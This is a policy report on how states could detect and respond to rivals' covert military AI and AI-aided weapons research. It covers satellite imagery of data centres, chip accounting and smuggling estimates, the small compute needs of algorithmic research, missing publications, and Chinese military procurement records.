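# Covert military AI research: how rival states could detect it and how they could respond

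## What covert military AI research is

Covert military AI research is research whose existence or purpose a state hides from its rivals, and which either develops artificial intelligence (AI) for war or uses AI to develop weapons of any kind. States did secret weapons research and had to guess at what others were building long before computers existed. AI is both a new subject for this research and a new tool for doing it. A state that succeeds may gain an advantage before its rivals know there is anything to respond to. Those rivals have to find out that the work exists and decide what to do while they are still unsure.

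Building military AI means producing software that picks out targets, steers a drone without a pilot, or finds and exploits weaknesses in an opponent's computers. AI-aided weapons research means using AI to develop any sort of weapon, which may itself contain no AI. Researchers can use AI to simulate the airflow around a warhead, search through thousands of candidate alloys, or propose designs for engineers to try.

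Definitions in the literature tend to cover AI software better than the weapons it helps to design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as any AI system that a national military develops, operates or uses. This includes a targeting model and a design tool that an army runs itself, but not a weapon that the tool helped to design. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, focuses more on weapons. Its examples of advances that could upset deterrence include coatings that absorb radar, magnetic sensors that find submarines, methods of breaking encryption, and denser batteries that keep drones in the air for longer. Scientists already work on all of these, and AI would matter by making them arrive sooner.

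### Covert, classified, dual use, illegal

This report calls military AI research covert if a state hides from its rivals either that the research exists or what it is for. American officials use the word more narrowly. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, explains that a covert operation conceals who sponsors it, while a clandestine one conceals the activity itself, so a secret laboratory would be clandestine. The distinction hardly matters to a rival that wants to know what it may one day have to fight.

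Classified research is a much larger category than covert research. A state classifies information when it restricts who may see it, and it can do that while publicly acknowledging that the programme exists. The US Department of Defense makes this distinction in its rules for special access programmes, which guard some secrets more tightly than ordinary classification does. Under *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the department admits that an "acknowledged" programme exists but classifies its technologies, materials and techniques. It hides the existence of an "unacknowledged" programme from everyone without authorisation. A historical example is Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for defence against ballistic missiles (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2013). For a few unacknowledged programmes, the Secretary of Defense also waives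 the normal reports to Congress, and only eight senior legislators may hear of the programme, according to FAS.

A programme whose details are secret is classified but not covert if the state acknowledges it, and both if the state does not. The distinction is less clear when a state acknowledges a facility but lies about its purpose. For example, a state might announce a centre for weather modelling and design warheads there. Its rivals would know about the building, and perhaps even how many chips it holds, but be wrong about what it is used for. How wrong rivals must be before a programme counts as covert is a matter of degree. If they know that a programme develops AI for targeting and lack only the accuracy figures, it is classified but not covert.

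None of this need be unlawful. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) openly sets out the aim of keeping advanced systems and technologies "from adversary knowledge", and surrounds the practice with committees, legal reviews and annual reports. The companion instruction tells the under secretary for research to identify technology development, prototyping, experimentation and testing that need this protection, so secrecy can begin long before there is a weapon. (The clearest rules are American because the United States publishes them. Even there, as FAS points out, the department considered the 1997 version of the instruction too sensitive to release. Published rules give no measure of how much any state actually hides.)

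A treaty violation also requires a rule that the state has accepted and that forbids the work. Fujimoto and Benz list development, testing, production, deployment and use as the stages that arms control agreements can restrict. A ban on deployment alone leaves secret development lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, forbids development, so a hidden AI-aided search for new nerve agents as weapons would break it from the first day. A hidden targeting model breaks no comparable rule, and Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 sets no limits. Most secret military research likewise breaks no such rule, so rivals may dislike it but have no legal complaint.

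A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, regardless of how any state uses it. Nearly all general-purpose AI is dual use, and most of its funding is private. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. An army can therefore use a research tool that it could not have afforded to build.

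### Three cases

The Maven Smart System is an example of an announced programme with secret results. *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (GZERO Media, 2026) traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort video footage by computer. The software company Palantir built the present system, which puts battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map and uses AI to detect targets. Rivals know all this, but they know less about how often the system is wrong, and the Pentagon has lately disclosed less about who is in charge. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office responsible for Maven, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, now names only two leaders on its website, and that spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. This is still classified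 research rather than covert research, because foreign analysts know Maven exists and can treat it as a possible threat without knowing who runs it.

A civilian laboratory whose model passes to the army is harder to classify. During 2026 the Pentagon opened its classified networks to models and infrastructure from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The department announced the agreements, so they are not covert, but their terms are less visible. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request.

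On Fujimoto and Benz's definition, such a model becomes military as soon as the army operates it. The point at which it is trained on secret data may matter more. Until 2026, commercial language models on classified networks could read secret documents but not learn from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to copy a company's model into an accredited data centre and train the copy on material such as surveillance reports. There would then be two models, one that the public can use and one that only the army has. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September US officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. If a state did the same and hid the copying, the programme would be covert, even though the most expensive step, training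 the original, had taken place in the open and for civilian reasons.

The last case is an imaginary hidden data centre that designs missiles. This is AI-aided weapons research, and it is covert whether the state conceals the building or only the missiles. It violates a treaty only if the state has accepted a limit that covers such missiles or their development. The AI inside might be an ordinary commercial model. Pruet and colleagues are particularly worried about this kind of place because discoveries made in a small data centre "may also be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They present this as a possibility and do not measure it. The data centre produces only designs, which the state must still build into missiles before it can use them.

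### From idea to fielding

A design goes through several stages before it can provide a military advantage, and these stages differ for hardware and software. The last stage is fielding, which means putting a system into service with military units.

| Stage | A missile | A targeting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | Someone, or some AI system, proposes a shape, fuel or material | Engineers choose a task, such as spotting launchers in satellite images |
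| Experiment | Simulations and bench trials show whether the idea can work | Short training runs on sample data |
| Prototype | A workshop builds a few working examples | Engineers train a full model on military data |
| Test | The missile flies | Operators try the model in exercises or on records of past battles |
| Production | A factory builds missiles in numbers | Technicians copy a file and supply the chips to run it |
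| Fielding | Units receive the missile and train with it | Units connect the model to their sensors and chain of command |

AI can speed up the stages at the top of the missile column more easily than those at the bottom. A simulation may replace a hundred bench trials, but people still have to pour the propellant and flight-test the missile. The targeting model has almost no separate production stage. Fielding remains slow for both. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the organisation absorbs it, and secondarily on the technology.

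AI developers need processing power, or compute, both to train models and to run them. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. This happens before the model is used and takes an enormous amount of compute. According to figures that Pruet and colleagues cite, the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest models of 2010. Running a model means using it once it is trained, and each question or task uses a small additional amount of compute.

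Until 2024, training was the main route to a more capable system. Developers then found that models do better on hard problems when they use more compute to reason before answering. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders who test a model with little compute may badly underestimate what it can do with a lot. The owners of the hidden missile centre might therefore never train a model, because they could run an existing one with large amounts of compute. Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring how long a country would need to turn its civilian computing to a national purpose, which they call "Compute Mobilization Latency". If that time is short, a country with a large civilian AI industry could quickly redirect its computing to military work.

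### What AI now does for research and for armies

How much AI speeds up research is in dispute, and the organisations with the most data on it also sell AI. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the case for a substantial effect on science was getting stronger daily, but that very few measurements existed and nobody could soundly project them forward. According to their account, which comes from an AI developer, a single model could by then write software, solve certain kinds of advanced mathematical problem and forecast world events about as accurately as experts. AI had shown promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors, which could make submarine detectors far more sensitive, but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

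Opinions vary widely on how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues cite the Microsoft chief executive's stated goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down by helping researchers make better predictions from wrong theories. A company's goal is weak evidence. Any assessment from February 2026 is also weak evidence now, except as a minimum, because newer models have been released since. The most important gap for this report is that none of this evidence measures how much AI speeds up a weapons laboratory, and a laboratory that knew would have good reason to keep it secret.

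Military use is easier to document, at least for the United States. Lonergan lists possible advantages in intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office work. Several of these uses were reported in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that AI screened incoming data first so that human analysts could concentrate on analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Manson's unnamed sources said that Maven was running Claude, a language model from Anthropic. GZERO Media reported that the system recommended what to strike and with which weapon, and that a human made the final decision.

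The number of targets had reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. This count doesn't show how much AI added, because it also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many targets planners had prepared beforehand, and nobody has published a comparison with the same campaign run without AI. The pace did not settle the war, which was still going on nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

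Much of the rest is office work. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that most military AI goes into maintenance, logistics and supply. MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms* repeats the Pentagon's statement that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its internal platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. That figure doesn't measure how much the platform helped them do their jobs.

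### Why a hidden advance worries rivals

To compare forces, military planners count an opponent's missiles, ships and aircraft and estimate how well each would perform. They use the results to decide how much to build and to judge whether they could survive a war. A covert AI programme can make the performance estimates wrong without changing the number of weapons.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because the attacker cannot expect to find them. Suppose that from 2030 AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, well within the service life of the submarines that the United States now plans. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the tenfold speed-up is a generous assumption because sensors need trials at sea, which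 more computing power cannot speed up. But even a small part of that progress might be enough to make the submarines detectable. A state that could locate its rival's submarines would have weakened the rival's deterrent without launching a ship, while the rival still believed its submarines were safe.

Governments have kept highly valuable discoveries secret before. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before others described it in the open literature. The discovery involved no new weapon that foreign analysts could have counted.

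A state that sees too little of a rival's military AI research may grow complacent, Pruet and colleagues write, or it may become frightened enough to strike first, because waiting is tolerable only if the state believes it will have time to respond. Ignorance can do this harm even when the rival has no secret programme, since a state that could not have detected one cannot rule it out and has to plan against a force that may not exist.

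## Traces left by chips and data centres

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A building that holds tens of thousands of them needs a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment outside, and satellites can photograph both. The chips also leave records with manufacturers, shippers and, because they often cross borders, customs offices. A rival state that suspects a covert programme can search for either kind of trace. Big projects leave much stronger traces of both kinds than small ones.

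Most public knowledge of how well data centres can be detected comes from civilians. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the non-profit research institute maps large AI data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Governments also have their own satellites, sensors and interception, known as national technical means, so they could probably find at least as much as civilians have.

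### What analysts look for

Analysts usually have some idea of where to look for a data centre. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, though sometimes it knows only the county. After the New York Times alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for newly cleared land. They found large new buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

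A big, pale, flat-roofed hall might just as well be a warehouse or a factory. According to Epoch AI, a data centre differs from these in having all of the following:

- Cooling equipment, which looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building.
- A substation, which takes in high-voltage power from the grid. American substations are usually open lots full of metal structures, while Chinese ones often sit inside a building with cables coming out.

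The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by an imagery analyst, says that a large hall with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. A data centre's main features are recognisable only if each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, and seeing the small fans on some chillers requires even sharper images.

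Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Cleared ground, foundations, steel frames and roofs appear in a predictable order, and most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Images can also expose false claims about progress. In April 2025 the company building a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frames were only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

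It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, dates the opening of each building from small signs such as parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears over the fans. The smears show that the fans are turning, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, which gave outsiders about 20 months to notice it.

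Heat may become a more direct clue. The Federation of American Scientists suggests viewing data centres with thermal cameras, which could detect warm roofs, chillers and substations. The imagery company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can resolve heat sources 3.5 metres across. Thermal monitoring of data centres is still a proposal for further research, so its accuracy is unknown.

### From cooling fans to chips

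Epoch AI estimates a site's compute in stages. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then predicts how much heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

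The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. A building's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total power. Epoch AI assumes that, for a company like Google, total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power, which puts the building's IT power between about 175 MW (210.5 divided by 1.2) and 210.5 MW.

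The number of chips this power can run depends on their type. Satellites cannot photograph the inside of the building, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from who owns the building and what chips that owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.19 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Huawei's chips are much less efficient. Horinger has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.10 kilowatts each. The table applies both rates to the Omaha building.

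| IT power of the building | With the Omaha site's average mix of chips | With Huawei chips as at Horinger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 175 MW | 147,000 H100-equivalents | 84,000 H100-equivalents |
| 210.5 MW | 177,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |

Mistaking one kind of chip for the other would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about 1.8, even if power were measured perfectly.

The power estimates are fairly accurate. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its model was almost exactly right for both. For sites where it had another figure for comparison, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy. The product specifications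 would allow errors of up to a factor of two, depending on how hard the equipment runs.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and so estimated its power capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size.

Errors like these would matter little to a state that only wanted to know whether its rival had built a giant data centre. But Epoch AI has had a lot of help from the owners of the sites it studies. The Omaha estimate draws on regulatory filings, and the Horinger estimate on company disclosures. The owner of a covert site would presumably publish neither, and nobody has tested the method on a site whose owner was trying to mislead analysts.

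### Why smaller sites escape notice

News organisations pay less attention to smaller data centres, which may also occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and lack the distinctive equipment of larger sites. Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centres under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. The 96 sites in its database average about 157 MW of IT power. The Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

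Detection depends on what an analyst already knows as well as a site's size, so 100 MW is not a physical limit. An analyst who already had the address might recognise a site half that size, while an analyst searching a whole country might miss one twice as large. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find even the largest data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Some large ones also lack visible cooling. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

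A site with 100 MW of IT power is small by these standards, but at the Omaha and Horinger rates it supports between 48,000 and 84,000 H100-equivalents.

Tracking of AI data centres is improving quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By December 2026 Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is missing mostly because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is hidden. But a state that suspected a rival of covert research would still have to rule out many ordinary data centres. According to a Chinese research institute cited in Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024.

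### Counting the chips

Chip accounting means counting the chips that factories have made and subtracting those whose location is known. Some of the remaining chips might be in a covert data centre.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove that the processors went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

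The same subtraction for the whole world is too imprecise to reveal a single programme. Epoch AI's figures imply a global stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 1% error would be 220,000, more than the entire Omaha site. The count must also include chips that a rival makes at home, for which there may be no export records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so for now that gap in the records is fairly small.

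Smuggling also makes chips harder to count. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which gave buyers a reason to hide their purchases whether or not they had a military purpose. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

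Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating both ends of the trade. For the export end, it built a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legal channels in 2024 and 2025. These chips total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, mostly tied to Megaspeed and to an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that might be wrong and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for unreported smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000.

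Epoch AI estimated the import side by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, for example, it assumed roughly 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass vendors, the median estimate was about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both the import and export calculations many times with randomly drawn inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the export side because court documents contain specific quantities.

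The least reliable input is the share of smuggling that gets discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The available evidence doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies. The two calculations roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they rely on some of the same cases and news reports, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

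Customs records can provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though a mismatch in trade statistics can have other causes.

C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Traders also sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Far more money may flow through companies with opaque ownership. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion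 of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The university purchases and the shipments are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly named.

None of these figures measures military research. Most of the universities and institutes have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, but this does not show what they used the chips for. One grey-market order of $120 million was for a maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks to learn how buyers use the chips and how they get around the controls.

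### Research on a handful of chips

Inventing a better way to train the largest models may take very little compute, even though the training itself takes enormous amounts. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best openly available models when they came out, and estimated from the original papers how much hardware the researchers had used for each. About half of the innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100 chips. The researchers who developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used a single machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

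In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a cluster of eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. At the Omaha and Horinger rates, one would draw 10 to 17 kilowatts, thousands of times less than the data centres that satellite analysts already tend to miss. Chip accounting would be no more likely to find it. The 56 chips in C4ADS's university records would be enough for seven such clusters if they were H100s.

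Barnett's figures may understate how much compute this research needs. He counted only the experiments described in the published papers, so his totals leave out failed attempts and most later tests of whether an idea still helps in a much bigger model. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly at scale. A laboratory that wanted to advance the frontier would need more compute to find the ones that do work at scale, which would make it easier to detect. But researchers short of chips might find ways to manage with fewer.

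The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has also roughly doubled every year. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would require about 1,000 H100s. These chips would still draw only 1 to 2 MW.

These results concern methods for training language models, and Barnett did not study military systems. A weapons laboratory might need far more compute to run its models than to improve them, or it might adopt methods that civilians had already published. The results do show that satellites and chip counts cannot rule out covert research on AI methods, though they are much better at detecting an attempt to train or run very large models.

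### What a building does not reveal

Even a large data centre in plain view may not look like one. Taipei Times (2026) describes Huawei's largest, in the hills of Guizhou province, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a bridge. Analysts who recognise a data centre may still not know who is using it, because deals between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. Epoch AI lists the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as a user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative", even though the site is in the United States and belongs to a public company.

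The type of work a site does is even harder to identify. A weather centre that secretly designed warheads would need the same sort of chips, cooling and power as a genuine one. Outsiders can estimate how much computing a site could do, but they would need access to the site, its records or its staff to learn what it computes.

A building site south-west of Beijing shows how much guesswork this leaves. According to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, the Financial Times first reported on the site on 30 January 2025, after obtaining satellite images of it. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and US officials believed that China was building a wartime command centre there. A former US intelligence official thought it would probably replace a Cold War command centre in the Western Hills (Construction Briefing, 2025).

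Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and one of the newspaper's sources, saw signs of "several possible underground facilities" but wanted more data before fully assessing them, according to Taiwan News. Nobody had yet seen a military presence at the site.

The theory that the complex might hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who was giving his personal opinion. AGI means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster points out that the site is huge, has room to expand and is near a lake that could supply cooling water. The site's military purpose would also explain the heavy security.

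All of this would also be true if the army were building only a command centre, so it is hardly evidence for a data centre. Webster says his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government committed to such a project would try to hide the evidence. That may be so, but it means that a lack of evidence could never count against his theory. Power lines and cooling equipment far beyond what a command centre needs would be a better reason to take the theory seriously. For now, the data centre and the AI programme are conjecture, and even the bunkers are only inferred from excavations.

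## Traces left by people, purchases and weapons tests

Besides chips, a covert programme needs people with the right expertise, companies to supply it and, for most weapons, a place to test them. These also leave traces, and some can reveal what the programme is for, which a photograph of a data centre rarely can.

### Papers that stop appearing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out that other countries were secretly researching an atomic bomb, because their scientists had stopped publishing about uranium. He knew the field well, because two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without a neutron striking them. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, but went on following uranium research whenever he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, articles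 on the subject had appeared regularly in foreign journals before the war but had now disappeared. The Linda Hall Library, which specializes in science, reports that he found nothing on fission from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years.

Flerov concluded that the work had become a military secret. He wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, and to Stalin, whom he warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning Soviet research. The reception of his own discovery may have been another clue. Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, recalled that the complete lack of an American response to it had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. (The remark is second-hand: JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes it from a book by the physicist Herbert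 York.)

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that research was being kept secret, but not how far it had progressed. He correctly believed that the Germans, British and Americans were all working on a bomb. But the gap in the journals looked the same for the German project, which began to stall in 1942, as for the American one, which tested a bomb in 1945.

It is also uncertain how much his inference mattered. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says Soviet spies had been sending home secret information on foreign bomb research since autumn 1941. The government did not order uranium research to resume until September 1942, so the missing papers were at most one of several reasons for that decision.

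The same method would be harder to use on AI. Flerov knew how often physicists had published before the war, and in 1942 there were few innocent reasons for a whole field to stop publishing in three countries at once. AI companies also stop publishing to protect commercial secrets, so a gap in the AI literature is weaker evidence of military work.

Analysts can still learn from the papers that are published. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely collects scientific papers and checks them for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. He expects this to catch mainly researchers who break the rules openly, for example because they believe in publishing. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions that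 a CSET researcher has reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Such articles indicate what Chinese strategists discuss in public, which may differ from what laboratories build.

Recruits may also leave a trace by vanishing from public work. A suspecting state could list the leading people in a field and watch for those who stop giving talks, publishing or changing jobs in public. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers in advanced AI, which would make the list long but manageable. But a covert programme might need very few of them. Kurchatov's laboratory, which led the Soviet bomb project, had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. A hundred people would be less than 1% of the AI list, and many more than that probably retire, change careers or join a secretive company every year. A cluster of departures would be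 more suspicious if the people had complementary skills, such as several specialists in sonar and several in machine learning.

Patents are even less useful, because governments can keep them secret. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard patented his ideas for releasing nuclear energy and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. As with missing papers, an analyst would have to notice which inventors had stopped filing.

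### What armies ask companies to build

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published itself. Researchers at CSET collected two sets, both from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices announcing who had won AI-related contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid.

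To find the award notices, McFaul and colleagues searched procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then classified each result as AI-related or not in two ways, by checking the project's title against a longer list of keywords and by using a language model. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. They defined AI broadly enough to include data labelling and robotics, but left out medical systems.

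They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were firms that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Eleven of the fifteen largest winners, however, were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence industry. The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, whereas China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military.

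The requests for proposals contain more detail about purpose. Probasco and colleagues found many that sought technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. One asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another sought AI to test the strength of encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. The researchers infer from this that the PLA may hope to read old intercepted messages. Many contractors had only three to six months to deliver, so the PLA was probably buying experiments and prototypes.

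These requests would show an American planner that China is trying to find submarines, but not whether it is succeeding, because they don't record which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is so open because it wants to reach commercial companies that have never worked for it. If so, a state that stops advertising what it needs loses some of the firms that could supply it. A covert programme may be able to tolerate this, since it could use the state-owned contractors that already win the most work. It could also advertise a harmless project first and hire the winner privately for the rest. McFaul and colleagues note that companies which do well on a public contract can gain access to non-public ones, which leave no record for researchers to collect.

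The CSET data therefore cover the least secret part of Chinese military AI. They include no classified contracts, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. A batch of award notices from January to April 2023 is also missing, which limits any measure of growth. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but it is 20% by their own counts. Company ownership is often unclear. Other researchers cannot easily check the quotations, because the requests for proposals are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents as sensitive.

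The totals also depend heavily on what counts as AI. The data company Datenna searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records dating back to 2020 for Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence". Its report *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) lists 1,617 tenders, far fewer than CSET found in two years with a broader definition. A rise in either count could reflect more military AI or just more frequent use of the term.

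Such records may be most useful to a suspecting state as a baseline. If the PLA requested undersea sensors every month and then stopped, analysts would have a reason to look further, much as Flerov did. They would still have to consider whether the PLA had cut the budget, found a permanent supplier or moved its website.

### Informants and intercepted messages

An informant can reveal a programme's achievements as well as its existence. Flerov had only missing papers to go on, but Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, delivered its research. In September 1944 Kurchatov reported that he had spent a month studying a new 3,000-page batch of material. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, so they may understate the spies' contribution in order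 to credit its scientists, but even a year is a large gain from a handful of people. Human sources, including defectors, have also exposed other hidden programmes.

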